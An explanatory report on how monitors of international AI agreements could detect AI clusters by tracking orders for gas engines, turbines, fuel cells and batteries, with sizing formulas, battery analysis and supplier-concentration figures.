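# Monitoring Gas Engines, Fuel Cells and Batteries Bought to Power AI Clusters

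## The equipment, and the monitoring it might escape

An AI cluster is a large group of specialized chips, wired together to train or run artificial intelligence models. A facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip researchers most often use as a yardstick, draws about 10 MW continuously, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements. Developers are now planning sites a hundred times that size. Until recently, nearly all the power for AI clusters came through the public grid. In the United States a new grid connection can take years, so a growing number of developers build a power plant next to the data center and start operating without a connection.

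Unlike the plants utilities build, most of these consist of many smaller machines: piston engines burning natural gas, turbines adapted from jet engines, fuel cells, and batteries to steady the supply. Modular power means generation or storage built from such units, each between a few hundred kilowatts and about 100 MW. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey of US projects by the data firm Cleanview, describes an extreme case at Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, where 813 gas generators of 450 kW each are planned, for a total of 366 MW.

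That matters to anyone trying to locate large clusters. A handful of companies make the very large turbines that utilities buy, so a monitor could plausibly watch them all. Would watching those companies still reveal a cluster powered by hundreds of small units from many sellers?

### Why anyone would watch power equipment

Several research groups have outlined international agreements that would limit AI development, for instance by capping the computation a developer may use to train one model. Such a cap depends on finding undeclared data centers. Chips are the most obvious clue, followed by electricity, which every cluster needs, and suppliers' records.

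In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list energy monitoring among ten methods. A monitor would get grid data through espionage or from devices that measure grid activity, use the energy reaching a site to estimate the computation done there, and check that estimate against the agreed limit. They warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Another method is to check customs records, where a surge of high-performance chips or other critical components into a region, far beyond what its declared facilities need, would point to a violation. They also list ways to evade each method, and one way to evade energy monitoring is to put the data center in a power plant. This was a hypothetical form of cheating in 2024, but something close to it is now ordinary commercial practice, for reasons unrelated to hiding.

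Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power use reveals much when clusters are small. They worry about distributed training, which splits a single training run across sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each could replace one site with 100,000. A site with 5,000 needs about 6 MW, roughly the consumption of 5,500 American homes, which they judge too little to expose a secret data center. The power needed for the same performance also falls over time, because chips deliver about 1.6 times more performance per watt each year. Partly for this reason, they would rather track chips, though they think an agreement would also benefit from monitoring data center construction.

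In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that public statements and privately disclosed documents from data center suppliers could help reveal hidden sites, because data centers contain many specialized components besides chips. They do not name power equipment in that entry. They class the idea as supplementary, along with fourteen other mechanisms that they consider either very limited in scope or clearly open to circumvention. However, they add that evading a weak check can expose a violator to a stronger one. For example, someone who builds in an unusual way has to hire unusual contractors, whose employees may reveal the project.

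*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the most definite claims about power. According to the draft, a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, so it needs large transmission lines, which are visible even on public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would also be visible. Once a site's power consumption looks anomalous, inspectors can visit it. The draft rates electrical power monitoring as very useful for international verification of clusters equivalent to 10,000 H100s or more, and gives it no mark for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. It lists supply-chain tracking as a separate method, focused on sales records for chips and servers.

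The transmission-line argument holds only if a cluster's power comes from elsewhere. A cluster with on-site gas engines needs a gas supply but may not need a large transmission line. *How to Catch a GPU* objects that an actor can generate power off the grid, and that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generation may make this look normal. Power monitoring also requires the cooperation of utilities, which limits its use against an adversary.

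So these proposals would monitor power mainly where a site receives or consumes it, and any suppliers they name for tracking sell computing hardware. Tracking generator manufacturers would combine power monitoring with supplier tracking. This is appealing because generators are ordered before they produce any electricity, and the orders can be tracked without relying on a utility's meter.

### A few order books

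The simplest version of such monitoring concentrates on heavy-duty gas turbines. A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a set of blades, which spin a shaft connected to a generator. A heavy-duty turbine can generate up to several hundred megawatts. Utilities usually run them in combined cycle, using the hot exhaust to boil water and the steam to drive a second turbine. This turns more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity, so utilities favor it for plants that run all the time.

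GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi hold roughly 80% of the market for the largest and most efficient of these turbines, by Thomas's figure. A monitor who could read the three companies' order books would therefore see most large dedicated power plants, and see them early. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the three were taking orders into 2028 and 2029, with nonrefundable reservations for slots beyond that. The core of a single turbine weighs 300 to 500 tons and travels on specialized barges, rail cars and trailers. Building, installing and testing the plant takes another 24 to 30 months. Until ChatGPT arrived, only utilities and independent power producers had any reason to buy a turbine above 250 MW, so an unfamiliar buyer would have stood out.

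Monitoring orders for heavy-duty turbines would be cheap and give long warning, but AI developers mostly do not buy these machines. Of the 59 US data center projects with their own generation that Thomas reviewed, only one plans to use heavy-duty turbines on site. Some buyers must now wait until the early 2030s for delivery. A data center that relies on a single 400 MW turbine also loses all its power when that turbine fails, whereas one with twenty 20 MW machines loses only a twentieth when one fails. Monitoring only heavy-duty orders would have detected one of the 59 projects, and the owners of these projects announce them in press releases rather than hiding them.

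That slightly overstates how much the monitor would miss. The same three manufacturers also dominate the market for turbines derived from jet engines, so a monitor with access to all their orders would see considerably more than one limited to heavy-duty orders. Some developers also plan to start on small machines and move to a large combined-cycle plant later, keeping the small ones as backup. The heavy-duty order would then appear in the manufacturer's books, though the cluster may have been training models for two years by the time that plant runs. The monitor could also miss more, because the 80% is not fixed. Doosan Enerbility, a Korean manufacturer that has only recently begun producing turbines of the most advanced class, has already booked 1.9 GW of orders to serve xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Pandey and colleagues.

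### What developers buy instead

Most of this equipment is bought because it can supply power soon. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a megawatt of AI computing earns $10 million to $12 million a year in cloud revenue, so bringing 200 MW online six months early is worth $1 billion or more. Fuel efficiency matters little by comparison. They observe that the manufacturer that can take the order and promise a good delivery date tends to win the deal, almost regardless of specifications.

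The results can look improvised. The pipeline company Williams is building the Socrates South plant for Meta in Ohio. The plant is to supply 200 MW from 30 machines of four models: twelve turbines in two sizes from Solar Turbines, three turbines from Siemens, and fifteen piston engines from Caterpillar, which owns Solar Turbines.

**Gas engines** work like four-stroke car engines, but they burn natural gas and turn a generator. High-speed engines run at around 1,500 revolutions a minute. The 450 kW units planned for El Paso are at the small end; Caterpillar's common sets give roughly 2 MW, and Jenbacher's J624, which fits in a container, gives 4.5 MW. Medium-speed engines turn at about half the rate and give 7 to 20 MW. An 11 MW engine can be more than 14 meters long. Pandey and colleagues report that gas engines as a class take ten minutes to go from a cold start to full output, while Thomas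 reports that some Caterpillar sets go from zero to full load in about seven seconds.

Wärtsilä, Bergen Engines and Everllence are the main makers of medium-speed engines. Wärtsilä's business was historically in ships, and it now sells data centers the same engines that power cruise liners. Jenbacher, Caterpillar, Cummins and the Rolls-Royce subsidiary MTU lead the high-speed market, but that market is much more open. Many other companies can compete in it because a high-speed gas engine has functionally the same design as the diesel generators that data centers already keep for emergencies. Data centers have therefore long had good reason to order generator sets, so a monitor cannot tell from an order for more of them alone that a site makes all its own power.

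Developers like high-speed engines because they are widely available and arrive ready to run, sometimes on trucks. xAI used 34 truck-mounted systems when it set up its first Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2024. Engines also tolerate heat, dust and impure fuel better than many turbines do, and they contain less of the rare nickel and cobalt alloy that delays turbine production. Their drawback is maintenance, since a plant with several hundred engines needs a crew that services some of them every week. Medium-speed engines need less maintenance, but they are heavy, and installing and commissioning them can take up to ten months.

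**Aeroderivative turbines** are jet engines adapted to generate electricity. The manufacturer extends the engine's shaft, attaches a generator, and fits mufflers to the intake and exhaust. The engine runs on piped natural gas. GE Vernova's models are based on GE jet engines, Mitsubishi's on Pratt & Whitney's, and Siemens Energy's on Rolls-Royce's. Most produce 30 to 60 MW and reach full output in five to ten minutes. GE Vernova's LM2500, which produces about 34 MW, is one of the two designs that dominate the market. GE Vernova says the trailer-mounted version, the TM2500, can be running within 14 days of arrival.

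Installation is quick, but manufacturers have backlogs, with waits of 18 to 36 months on recent orders. Buyers have therefore turned to less usual suppliers. ProEnergy rebuilds old engines from Boeing 747s into 50 MW generating units. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner and had never sold a power plant, took an order for 29 turbines of 42 MW each from the data center developer Crusoe, with first deliveries due in 2027. Jet engines have many owners, and new sellers can use the engines to enter this market in a way that is not possible with heavy-duty machines.

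Data centers buy industrial gas turbines for the same purposes as aeroderivatives. Both run on the same cycle, but industrial turbines are designed for use on the ground from the start, with lower temperatures and simpler parts. They produce 5 to 50 MW and take about twenty minutes to reach full output. The best-known are Siemens Energy's SGT-800 and Solar Turbines' Titan series. Thomas labels the Titans aeroderivative, but Pandey and colleagues class them as industrial, which fits better because they don't derive from an aircraft engine. xAI's rented turbines in Memphis included 16 MW Titans, small enough to arrive on standard long-haul trucks.

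**Solid-oxide fuel cells** make electricity from natural gas without burning it. Oxygen from the air picks up electrons on one side of a hot ceramic layer and becomes oxide ions. The ions pass through the layer and combine with hydrogen stripped from the gas. The process produces water, carbon dioxide and an electric current. Bloom Energy is the main supplier so far. Its basic stack yields about 1 kW, and the company groups stacks into 65 kW modules and modules into 325 kW cabinets. The 2.45 GW of Bloom cells planned for Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI, would fill about 7,500 cabinets. Nobody has yet run a plant near that size; the largest operating at the end of 2025 were in the tens of megawatts.

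Fuel cells cost more than engines or turbines, at $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt compared with $1,700 to $2,000 for engines. But workers can install them in weeks on precast pads, and they emit almost no air pollution apart from carbon dioxide. At Project Jupiter, fuel cells replaced the gas turbines and diesel generators originally planned, partly because of local opposition. Bloom does not advertise how fast its cells start, and Pandey and colleagues infer from this that they are too slow for emergency backup.

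**Battery systems** are containers of cells that store electricity from another source and discharge it on demand. They are rated in megawatts for how fast they can deliver energy and in megawatt-hours for how much they can hold. Williams plans 176 Tesla Megapack containers, with a combined 339 MW and 678 MWh, for another Meta site in Ohio, at Bowling Green. Each container can deliver a little under 2 MW, and together they could run at full power for two hours.

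Sites buy batteries because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together during AI training, which can make the load jump or drop by megawatts in less than a second. No combustion engine can respond that fast. Batteries respond in milliseconds, so they absorb the swings while the generators run steadily. Other equipment can serve the same purpose. VoltaGrid, which supplies data centers with power from fleets of gas engines, pairs the engines with synchronous condensers, heavy spinning machines that smooth short disturbances, and Bergen has sold engines with flywheels. A site can therefore generate its own power without placing a large battery order, and even when there is such an order, it isn't conclusive evidence of how the site generates power.

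The table compares the types and includes a heavy-duty plant for reference. Most of the figures come from Pandey and colleagues, but those for the smallest engine, the fastest engine start and the batteries come from Thomas.

| Equipment | Output of one unit | Cold start to full output | Typical makers | Why a data center buys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed gas engine | 0.45–4.5 MW | About 10 minutes; seconds for some models | Jenbacher, Caterpillar, Cummins, MTU | Many sellers, fast set-up |
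| Medium-speed gas engine | 7–20 MW | About 10 minutes | Wärtsilä, Bergen, Everllence | Fewer units, less maintenance |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 5–10 minutes | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi | Installs in weeks, useful later as backup |
| Industrial gas turbine | 5–50 MW | About 20 minutes | Solar Turbines, Siemens Energy | Cheap to service, moves by ordinary truck |
| Solid-oxide fuel cell | 0.325 MW | Not advertised, probably slow | Bloom Energy | Little air pollution, installs in weeks |
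| Battery container | About 2 MW, 4 MWh | Milliseconds (already charged) | Tesla | Follows sudden swings in load |
| Heavy-duty turbine, combined cycle | Up to several hundred MW | 30 minutes or more | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi | Best fuel efficiency among turbines |

### Behind the meter, and sometimes off the grid

The industry calls this kind of generation behind-the-meter, meaning it sits on the customer's side of the electricity meter and its output need not pass through the public grid. The term off-grid is narrower and describes a site with no working grid connection. A data center can have both a behind-the-meter plant and a grid connection, and many will.

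Developers usually start with on-site power and connect to the grid later, an arrangement they call bridge power. The campus applies for a grid connection, runs on its own generators while it waits, and keeps them as backup once it is connected. The wait can be as long as seven years in the part of Virginia where data centers are most concentrated. At Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe is building a campus for Oracle and OpenAI, ten turbines with a combined 360 MW supply part of the power until the full connection is ready. Meta's El Paso plant is to run off-grid for its first five years, after which the local utility will probably seek to connect it. The Bowling Green plant is also to run off-grid, but Thomas found on satellite images that the site is within a few hundred feet of a large substation. He takes this, together with a letter from Meta about paying for network upgrades, as a sign that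 the plant will eventually connect.

Other developers plan to stay off the grid. The Monarch campus in West Virginia and the Joule campus in Utah, both built around thousands of Caterpillar engines, are planned without a utility connection. Suppliers encourage this. VoltaGrid and similar power-service companies own and run the generators and sell the data center electricity under a long contract, much as a utility would, and many equipment sellers tell customers never to seek a grid connection.

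A data center that trains models can easily follow that advice. If the power fails during a training run, the operator loses some time and resumes from the last saved copy, whereas a failure while the model is answering customers takes the product offline. Training can therefore tolerate a less reliable supply, with fewer spare generators. This is a problem for verification, because large training runs are the activity that the proposed agreements are most intended to limit.

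How much a utility knows about a site depends on which of these arrangements the site has chosen. If a campus is waiting for its connection, the utility has no meter readings yet, but it does have a request stating how much power the campus wants. The utility may have no records to hand over about a campus that never applies.

### How much of this exists

By mid-2026 Thomas had identified 59 US data center projects whose developers plan to generate their own power. Together the projects total about 90 GW, more than a quarter of all the data center capacity planned in the country. Developers announced 92% of that 90 GW after the start of 2025.

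Only about 2 GW of the 90 GW was operating, at four projects. xAI's two Colossus sites around Memphis accounted for 1,498 MW of that, the turbines at Abilene for 360 MW, and a Vantage data center in Sterling, Virginia, for 132 MW. Slightly more than 1% of the 90 GW was under construction, 36% had permits, and the remaining 60% had only been announced or was in early planning. Pandey and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that every major AI cluster outside xAI ran on grid power. Among existing clusters, a monitor who ignored modular power would therefore have missed little.

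It is hard to say how long that will hold. Thomas expects roughly 3 GW to be operating by the end of 2026. For the end of 2027, he estimates between 5 GW, if permitting delays many projects, and 13 GW, if every project with a signed tenant stays on schedule. He gives reasons to doubt the higher figure. New Mexico has blocked the gas pipeline meant to supply Project Jupiter, and a 400 MW engine plant in New Jersey, meant to power computing for Microsoft, has had trouble getting its air permit.

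## Working out how much equipment a cluster needs

A monitor who hears of an order for forty gas engines wants to know how large a cluster they could run. A monitor who already suspects a cluster wants to know how many engines to look for. One formula serves both purposes:

> number of units = chip power × site overhead × reserve margin ÷ output of one unit

Multiplying the first three terms gives the nameplate capacity the site has to install, in megawatts. Dividing that by the capacity of one machine gives the number of machines needed, rounded up to a whole number.

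### The terms and their usual ranges

**Chip power** for an H100 is 700 W by Nvidia's rating, according to *Compute at Scale* (2023), a survey of the data center industry, so 100,000 of them would draw 70 MW. But the servers' ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans need power too. Scher and Thiergart start from the data sheet for Nvidia's own H100 server and arrive at about 130 MW for 100,000 chips, or 1.3 kW per chip. The rule of thumb in *How to Catch a GPU*, 10 MW per 10,000 chips, gives 100 MW. The higher figure is safer for sizing generators, because the plant has to cover the most the servers can draw.

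**Site overhead** covers cooling and the losses in transformers and power supplies. The industry measures it with power usage effectiveness, the ratio of total site power to the power that reaches the computers. In the best data centers, supporting infrastructure takes as little as 5% of total power, according to *Compute at Scale*, a ratio of about 1.05. Smaller sites usually have higher ratios. Operators tend to quote yearly averages, but an off-grid plant has to meet demand on the hottest afternoon, when cooling uses the most power. Pandey and colleagues report that sites in Texas typically provide 1.4 to 1.5 times their computing load, mostly for this reason. A value of 1.2 suits an efficient site in a milder climate.

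**Reserve margin** is the extra capacity that keeps the site running when machines fail or need servicing. Vendors recommend at least N+1, which means the plant can lose any one machine and still meet the full load. N+1+1 adds another machine, so the plant can still meet the full load if one machine fails while another is being serviced. Pandey and colleagues work through two N+1+1 plants for a site needing 200 MW. One has 26 engines of 11 MW each, for a total of 286 MW, or 1.43 times the load. Normally, 23 of the engines run at about 80% of their capacity. The other plant has nine aeroderivative turbines of 30 MW each, for a total of 270 MW, or 1.35 times the load. The mixed plant at Socrates South has 306 MW to supply 200 MW, or 1.53 times the load.

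A plant made of many small machines can need less spare capacity, since each failure removes less power. *What 100+ Years of Grid Build-On Can't Deliver to AI Data Centers*, by Collicutt, compares options for a 250 MW load that must have power 99.9% of the time. It finds that large turbines need nearly 100 MW of spare capacity, while 2.5 MW engines need about 40 MW. Collicutt sells engines, so the exact figures may be biased, but the direction of the difference is right.

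The margin can be smaller than these values for training clusters, because training can tolerate interruptions. Pandey and colleagues say xAI in Memphis and Crusoe in Abilene could therefore avoid overbuilding for redundancy. Hot climates may need a larger margin because turbines lose output in hot air, so the nine-turbine plant might need ten or eleven turbines in the American Southwest.

### A cluster of 100,000 H100s

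Multiplying the 130 MW server load by 1.2 for overhead gives a site load of 156 MW. Multiplying by 1.2 again for reserve gives about 187 MW of nameplate capacity. The table shows how many machines that takes and repeats the calculation for a campus with 1 GW of computing, which needs 1,440 MW.

| Equipment | Output of one unit | Units for 130 MW of computing | Units for 1 GW of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
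| Small gas genset | 0.45 MW | 416 | 3,200 |
| High-speed gas engine (Jenbacher J624) | 4.25 MW | 45 | 339 |
| Medium-speed gas engine (Wärtsilä 50SG) | 17.9 MW | 11 | 81 |
| Trailer-mounted turbine (TM2500) | 35 MW | 6 | 42 |
| Fuel-cell cabinet (Bloom Energy Server 6.5) | 0.325 MW | 576 | 4,431 |
| Heavy-duty turbine, for comparison | About 400 MW | 1 | 4 |

The J624 rating used here is 4.25 MW, which *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) gives for the engines at a large Texas campus. Other accounts give 4.5 MW. The Wärtsilä figure comes from an order for 24 engines totaling 429 MW, described in Power Magazine's *Engine Power Plants Surge as Data Centers Drive Unprecedented Demand*. The fuel-cell rating comes from Bloom Energy's current data sheet (2026).

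When developers say "1 GW", some count only the computers and others count the whole site. If the figure already includes cooling, every entry in the last column falls by a sixth.

A percentage margin can also mislead when the machines are large. The site load is 156 MW, so five trailer turbines can carry it, and a sixth as a spare meets N+1. If one turbine is in maintenance and another fails, the remaining four produce 140 MW and the site has to shut down some of its chips. A site that wanted to cover both outages (N+1+1) would order seven. With 4.25 MW engines, 37 can carry the load, so the same 20% margin provides eight spares and much more security.

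For fuel cells, the count in the table is probably too low. Hunterbrook's *Do Bloom's Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?* analyzed public records of Bloom's metered US installations and found that they typically deliver 80% to 90% of their rated output. At 80%, all 576 cabinets would produce 150 MW even with none broken, which is less than the site needs. Keeping the full reserve would take 640 cabinets at 90% output, or 720 at 80%. A contract between Bloom and the cloud company Nebius also suggests that more cabinets are needed. By Thomas's account, Nebius is to install 328 MW of fuel cells and is guaranteed about 250 MW.

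The formula can be tested against the campus that Vantage is building for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, which has 1.4 GW of computing. Pandey and colleagues put its engines at 2.3 GW, or 1.64 times the computing load, whereas the worked example uses 1.44. They attribute the extra capacity mainly to cooling, with another 10% to 17% for redundancy. A monitor who knew only the engine capacity and divided it by 1.44 would infer 1.6 GW of computing, about 14% too much. Thomas lists 620 engines totaling 2.58 GW for the same campus, which would lead the monitor to infer 1.8 GW. Some of the error therefore comes from the formula's factors and some from uncertainty about how many engines there are.

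The error can be larger over the ordinary range of conditions. If overhead is between 1.05 and 1.5 and reserve is between 1.1 and 1.5, a 187 MW plant could support between 64,000 and 125,000 H100s. This twofold uncertainty is acceptable for deciding which sites deserve a closer look, but it is too large to show that a declared site holds 20% more chips than its owner admits.

### The same megawatts with newer chips

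The choice of chip matters much more than overhead or reserve. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold annual improvement in computation per watt. At that rate, a 2026 chip would do about 6.6 times as much computation per watt as the H100, which dates from 2022. The 130 MW that runs 100,000 H100s would then run newer chips with the combined computing power of roughly 650,000 H100s. This is an extrapolation, and any particular 2026 chip may be well above or below the trend.

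A developer who only wants the computation of 100,000 H100s could get it from about 20 MW of such chips. With overhead and reserve, that requires 29 MW of nameplate capacity, which could come from seven 4.25 MW engines, 64 of the small gensets, or one trailer turbine with no spare. One 4.25 MW engine would be enough for the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, the level at which power monitoring becomes very useful according to the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A cluster that small is hard to tell from an ordinary business by its power use. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that a load of about 1 MW could equally be a large hospital, a hotel or a cold-storage warehouse.

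A fixed reporting threshold in megawatts would therefore become more permissive every year. To keep catching clusters of the same computing power, it would have to fall by more than a third annually. Better training methods add to the problem by reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that this amount falls about threefold each year.

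### How long batteries last

The formula doesn't work for batteries, because a battery makes no electricity. How long a battery can supply a site is the energy it stores divided by the power the site draws. The two-hour, 678 MWh system planned for Meta's Bowling Green site could power the 156 MW site in the worked example for a little over four hours. It would then have to be recharged, which at Bowling Green is the job of a 350 MW gas plant.

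Other gas-powered projects have even less storage relative to their size. The plan for the Joule campus in Utah includes 1.1 GWh of batteries and 4 GW of Caterpillar equipment. If the batteries had to supply all 4 GW, they would be empty in about 17 minutes.

A site could in principle run on solar panels and batteries alone, without gas. A constant load of 100 MW uses 1,200 MWh over a 12-hour night, and storing that much would take about 310 of the battery containers going to Bowling Green. During the day, the panels have to produce enough to run the site and recharge the batteries. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) calculated the equipment needed for a hypothetical 627 MW data center in West Texas. It assumed that the panels average 28.4% of their maximum output and that all their energy passes through a battery that returns 80% of it. Scaled down to a 100 MW load, its results are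 about 430 MW of solar panels and a 144 MW battery that can run for ten hours, holding 1,440 MWh. Sending daytime power straight to the servers would avoid some of the battery losses and reduce the panels needed to around 400 MW.

That system can power the site through a normal night, but S&P Global says it would not fully power the site during several days of weak sunshine, or when snow stays on the panels. If the panels produced only a fifth of their usual energy for three days, they would cover 20 MW of the 100 MW load, and the batteries would have to supply the other 80 MW for 72 hours. That is 5,760 MWh, or about 1,500 containers. If the panels produced nothing, the batteries would need 7,200 MWh.

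The batteries also have to recharge afterwards, and an array that only just meets the average load has no surplus to recharge them. Recharging within a week would take about 150 MW of additional panels, for a total of about 580 MW. Alternatively, the developer could keep the smaller battery and build five times the original array, over 2,000 MW, so that even a dull day produced enough power.

| Supplying a constant 100 MW from solar and batteries | Solar capacity | Energy stored |
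|---|---|---|
| Through a normal night | About 430 MW | About 1,440 MWh |
| Through three days at a fifth of normal output, recharging within a week | About 580 MW | About 5,760 MWh |
| Through the same three days with the smaller battery | Over 2,000 MW | About 1,440 MWh |

These quantities explain why most developers choose gas. S&P Global puts the 20-year cost of its solar and battery system at $6.2 billion before tax credits, compared with $2.9 billion for a gas plant. The solar figure doesn't include the extra storage needed for dull days. Smaller solar and battery systems do exist. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a data center in Sparks, Nevada, since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries. By S&P Global's ratio, those panels would support a constant load of just under 3 MW, and the site also has the grid as backup.

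### Why generators need storage anyway

Developers who burn gas still buy batteries, mainly to absorb the swings in load that AI training causes. Power use falls each time the chips pause to exchange results and jumps back when they resume calculating.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulates this with values from published descriptions of data center loads. The cycle repeats about once a second, the chips calculate for 55% to 80% of it, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. If all 100,000 chips in the worked example were perfectly synchronized, the load would drop by 39 MW and recover every second or so. A swing this large depends on that synchronization. On one busy A100, an older Nvidia chip, the same paper reports a measured variation of only a few watts out of about 370 W.

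Measurements from real sites suggest that the simulated swings are about the right size. At xAI's Colossus 1, which started with 100,000 chips, Holbrook and colleagues report swings of 10 to 20 MW several times a second. That is about half the simulated drop or less, as one might expect if the chips aren't perfectly synchronized. A Google chart in SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* shows fluctuations of about 15 MW at an AI data center, compared with 1.5 MW at an ordinary cloud data center, where servers work on unrelated tasks and their fluctuations mostly cancel. Public data remain scarce, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI* (2026), which studies how these swings affect the grid, notes the absence of real-world measurements. It predicts smaller swings when a data center is answering users' questions, because fewer servers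 work in sync.

The load also changes abruptly when a training run starts, saves a copy of its progress or hits a fault. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts the rate of change at tens to hundreds of megawatts per second. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) reports a measured rate of 193.7 megawatts per second.

No gas generator can increase its output nearly that fast. Even a 187 MW plant built entirely from the Caterpillar engines that reach full load in seven seconds would add only about 27 MW per second, a seventh of the measured rate. An engine that is already running can respond faster than one starting from rest, but it still has to take in and burn more fuel, while the chips' demand changes within milliseconds.

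On the public grid, hundreds of generators share each disturbance, and the momentum of their spinning parts helps to absorb it. An off-grid site has only its own machines, so when the load jumps, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops. When the load falls, they speed up and the frequency rises. If the frequency moves too far from its normal value, protective equipment disconnects parts of the site. Repeated swings also twist the shafts between turbines and generators, which wears them out. Holbrook and colleagues report that this happened at Colossus 1 and led xAI to install a first phase of 150 MW of Tesla Megapacks.

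Turbines also have low-emission combustion systems that work properly only above roughly half load. A sudden drop in demand can push a turbine below that point, which sharply increases its output of nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide. If a battery absorbs the changes in demand, the turbine can stay at a steady load.

Fuel cells have no shaft to damage, but they also have no spinning mass to draw on, and they change their output slowly. Developers therefore pair them with supercapacitors, devices that hold electric charge on the surface of their electrodes and can release it almost instantly. When the load jumps, the supercapacitors cover the gap until the fuel cells catch up, then recharge. Holbrook and colleagues estimate from conversations with suppliers that Bloom provides about 2 MW of supercapacitors for every 3 MW of fuel cells. That ratio would mean about 125 MW of supercapacitors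 for the worked example and 1.6 GW for the 2.45 GW at Project Jupiter, whereas the largest existing installation has 58 MW. Pandey and colleagues had earlier reported Bloom's claim that its systems need no equipment to handle load swings. The two accounts would be consistent if Bloom sells the supercapacitors as part of its own package, in which case a monitor might never see a separate order for them.

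*Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) proposes using both a battery and a supercapacitor to handle the regular ripple in power demand during a training run and the large ramps at its start and end. Supercapacitors suit the ripple because they survive far more charging cycles than batteries, and a ripple of one cycle per second adds up to more than 80,000 cycles a day.

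### What a battery order can indicate

A monitor who knows that a battery order is going to a gas-powered data center can use it to roughly estimate the size of the gas plant. Liberty Energy, which supplies such sites, says that its clients' battery capacity averages 50% of their gas capacity in megawatts. At Bowling Green the figure is 97%. An order for 150 MW of batteries, the size of the first phase at Colossus 1, could therefore go with about 155 to 300 MW of gas generation. Sites also don't always buy all their batteries at once. Colossus had 324 MW of batteries by May 2025, and Thomas estimates that xAI is aiming for about 1 GW.

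Dividing a battery's megawatt-hours by its megawatts gives the number of hours it can run at full power, which suggests its purpose. A battery that runs for two hours or less can smooth a load or cover a short failure, but the site needs another source of electricity. If a buyer with a constant load of 100 MW orders well over 1,000 MWh of storage along with 400 MW or more of solar panels, the site may be meant to run without gas or the grid. A monitor who tracked only generators would miss such a site. However, solar farms and utilities also buy long-duration batteries in large quantities, so a monitor can infer little from the order without knowing what the batteries will be connected to.

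Grid-connected data centers also have a reason to buy storage. *EasyRider* (2026) notes that some new projects have failed to win approval because training loads can destabilize the grid.

The absence of a battery order is even weaker evidence, partly because flywheels and synchronous condensers can replace some of the batteries. *EasyRider* also proposes putting storage inside each server rack, where it would spread a millisecond-scale jump in load over thirty seconds or more, and *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* describes another device for the rack. A developer who adopted either design could buy the storage together with the servers. The load on the generators would then change gradually, and no one's records would show a purchase of large battery containers.

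## Finding out how many suppliers must be watched

Once a monitor knows roughly how many machines a cluster needs, the next step is to find out which companies could have sold them. Two counts from 2026 seem to disagree. Thomas finds that five manufacturers account for 94% of the equipment he could identify at US data centers planning their own power supply. Holbrook and colleagues track more than 30 manufacturers and count 22 that have each won off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier.

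Modular power is barely harder to monitor than heavy-duty turbines if reports from five companies are enough. A monitor that needs reports from 22, and perhaps another ten next year, will spend much of its time looking for new sellers. Both counts can be right, because a few companies supply most of the capacity today, but the number of alternatives is growing quickly and a small cluster could already buy from almost any of them.

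### Five manufacturers with 94%

Thomas adds up the megawatts of equipment in permits and at completed plants. INNIO, fourth on his list, is the Munich-based maker of Jenbacher engines.

| Manufacturer | What it sells to data centers | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar | Gas engines, and turbines from its subsidiary Solar | 8,829 MW | 33% |
| GE Vernova | Gas turbines | 8,615 MW | 32% |
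| Bloom Energy | Fuel cells | 3,852 MW | 14% |
| INNIO | Gas engines | 2,847 MW | 11% |
| ProEnergy | Turbines rebuilt from old jet engines | 1,050 MW | 4% |

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market divided equally among 100 companies scores 100. Thomas's five shares give 1,089 + 1,024 + 196 + 121 + 16 = 2,446. The companies that hold the remaining 6% can add at most 20 points, since none of them is larger than ProEnergy.

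Four companies of equal size would score 2,500, about the same as this market. The thresholds in US merger guidelines are less useful here because they are about pricing power, which doesn't concern a monitor. The guidelines that the Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023 call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Their 2010 guidelines set that threshold at 2,500, and this market would have fallen just short of it.

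The shares cover only part of the capacity developers are planning. The five companies' capacity and 94% share imply a total of about 26.8 GW, but Thomas classes 35.6 GW as permitted, under construction or operating. If other manufacturers supplied all of the remaining 8.8 GW, the five companies' share would fall from 94% to 71%. Neither total includes the 53 GW that developers have only announced, for which many equipment choices could change.

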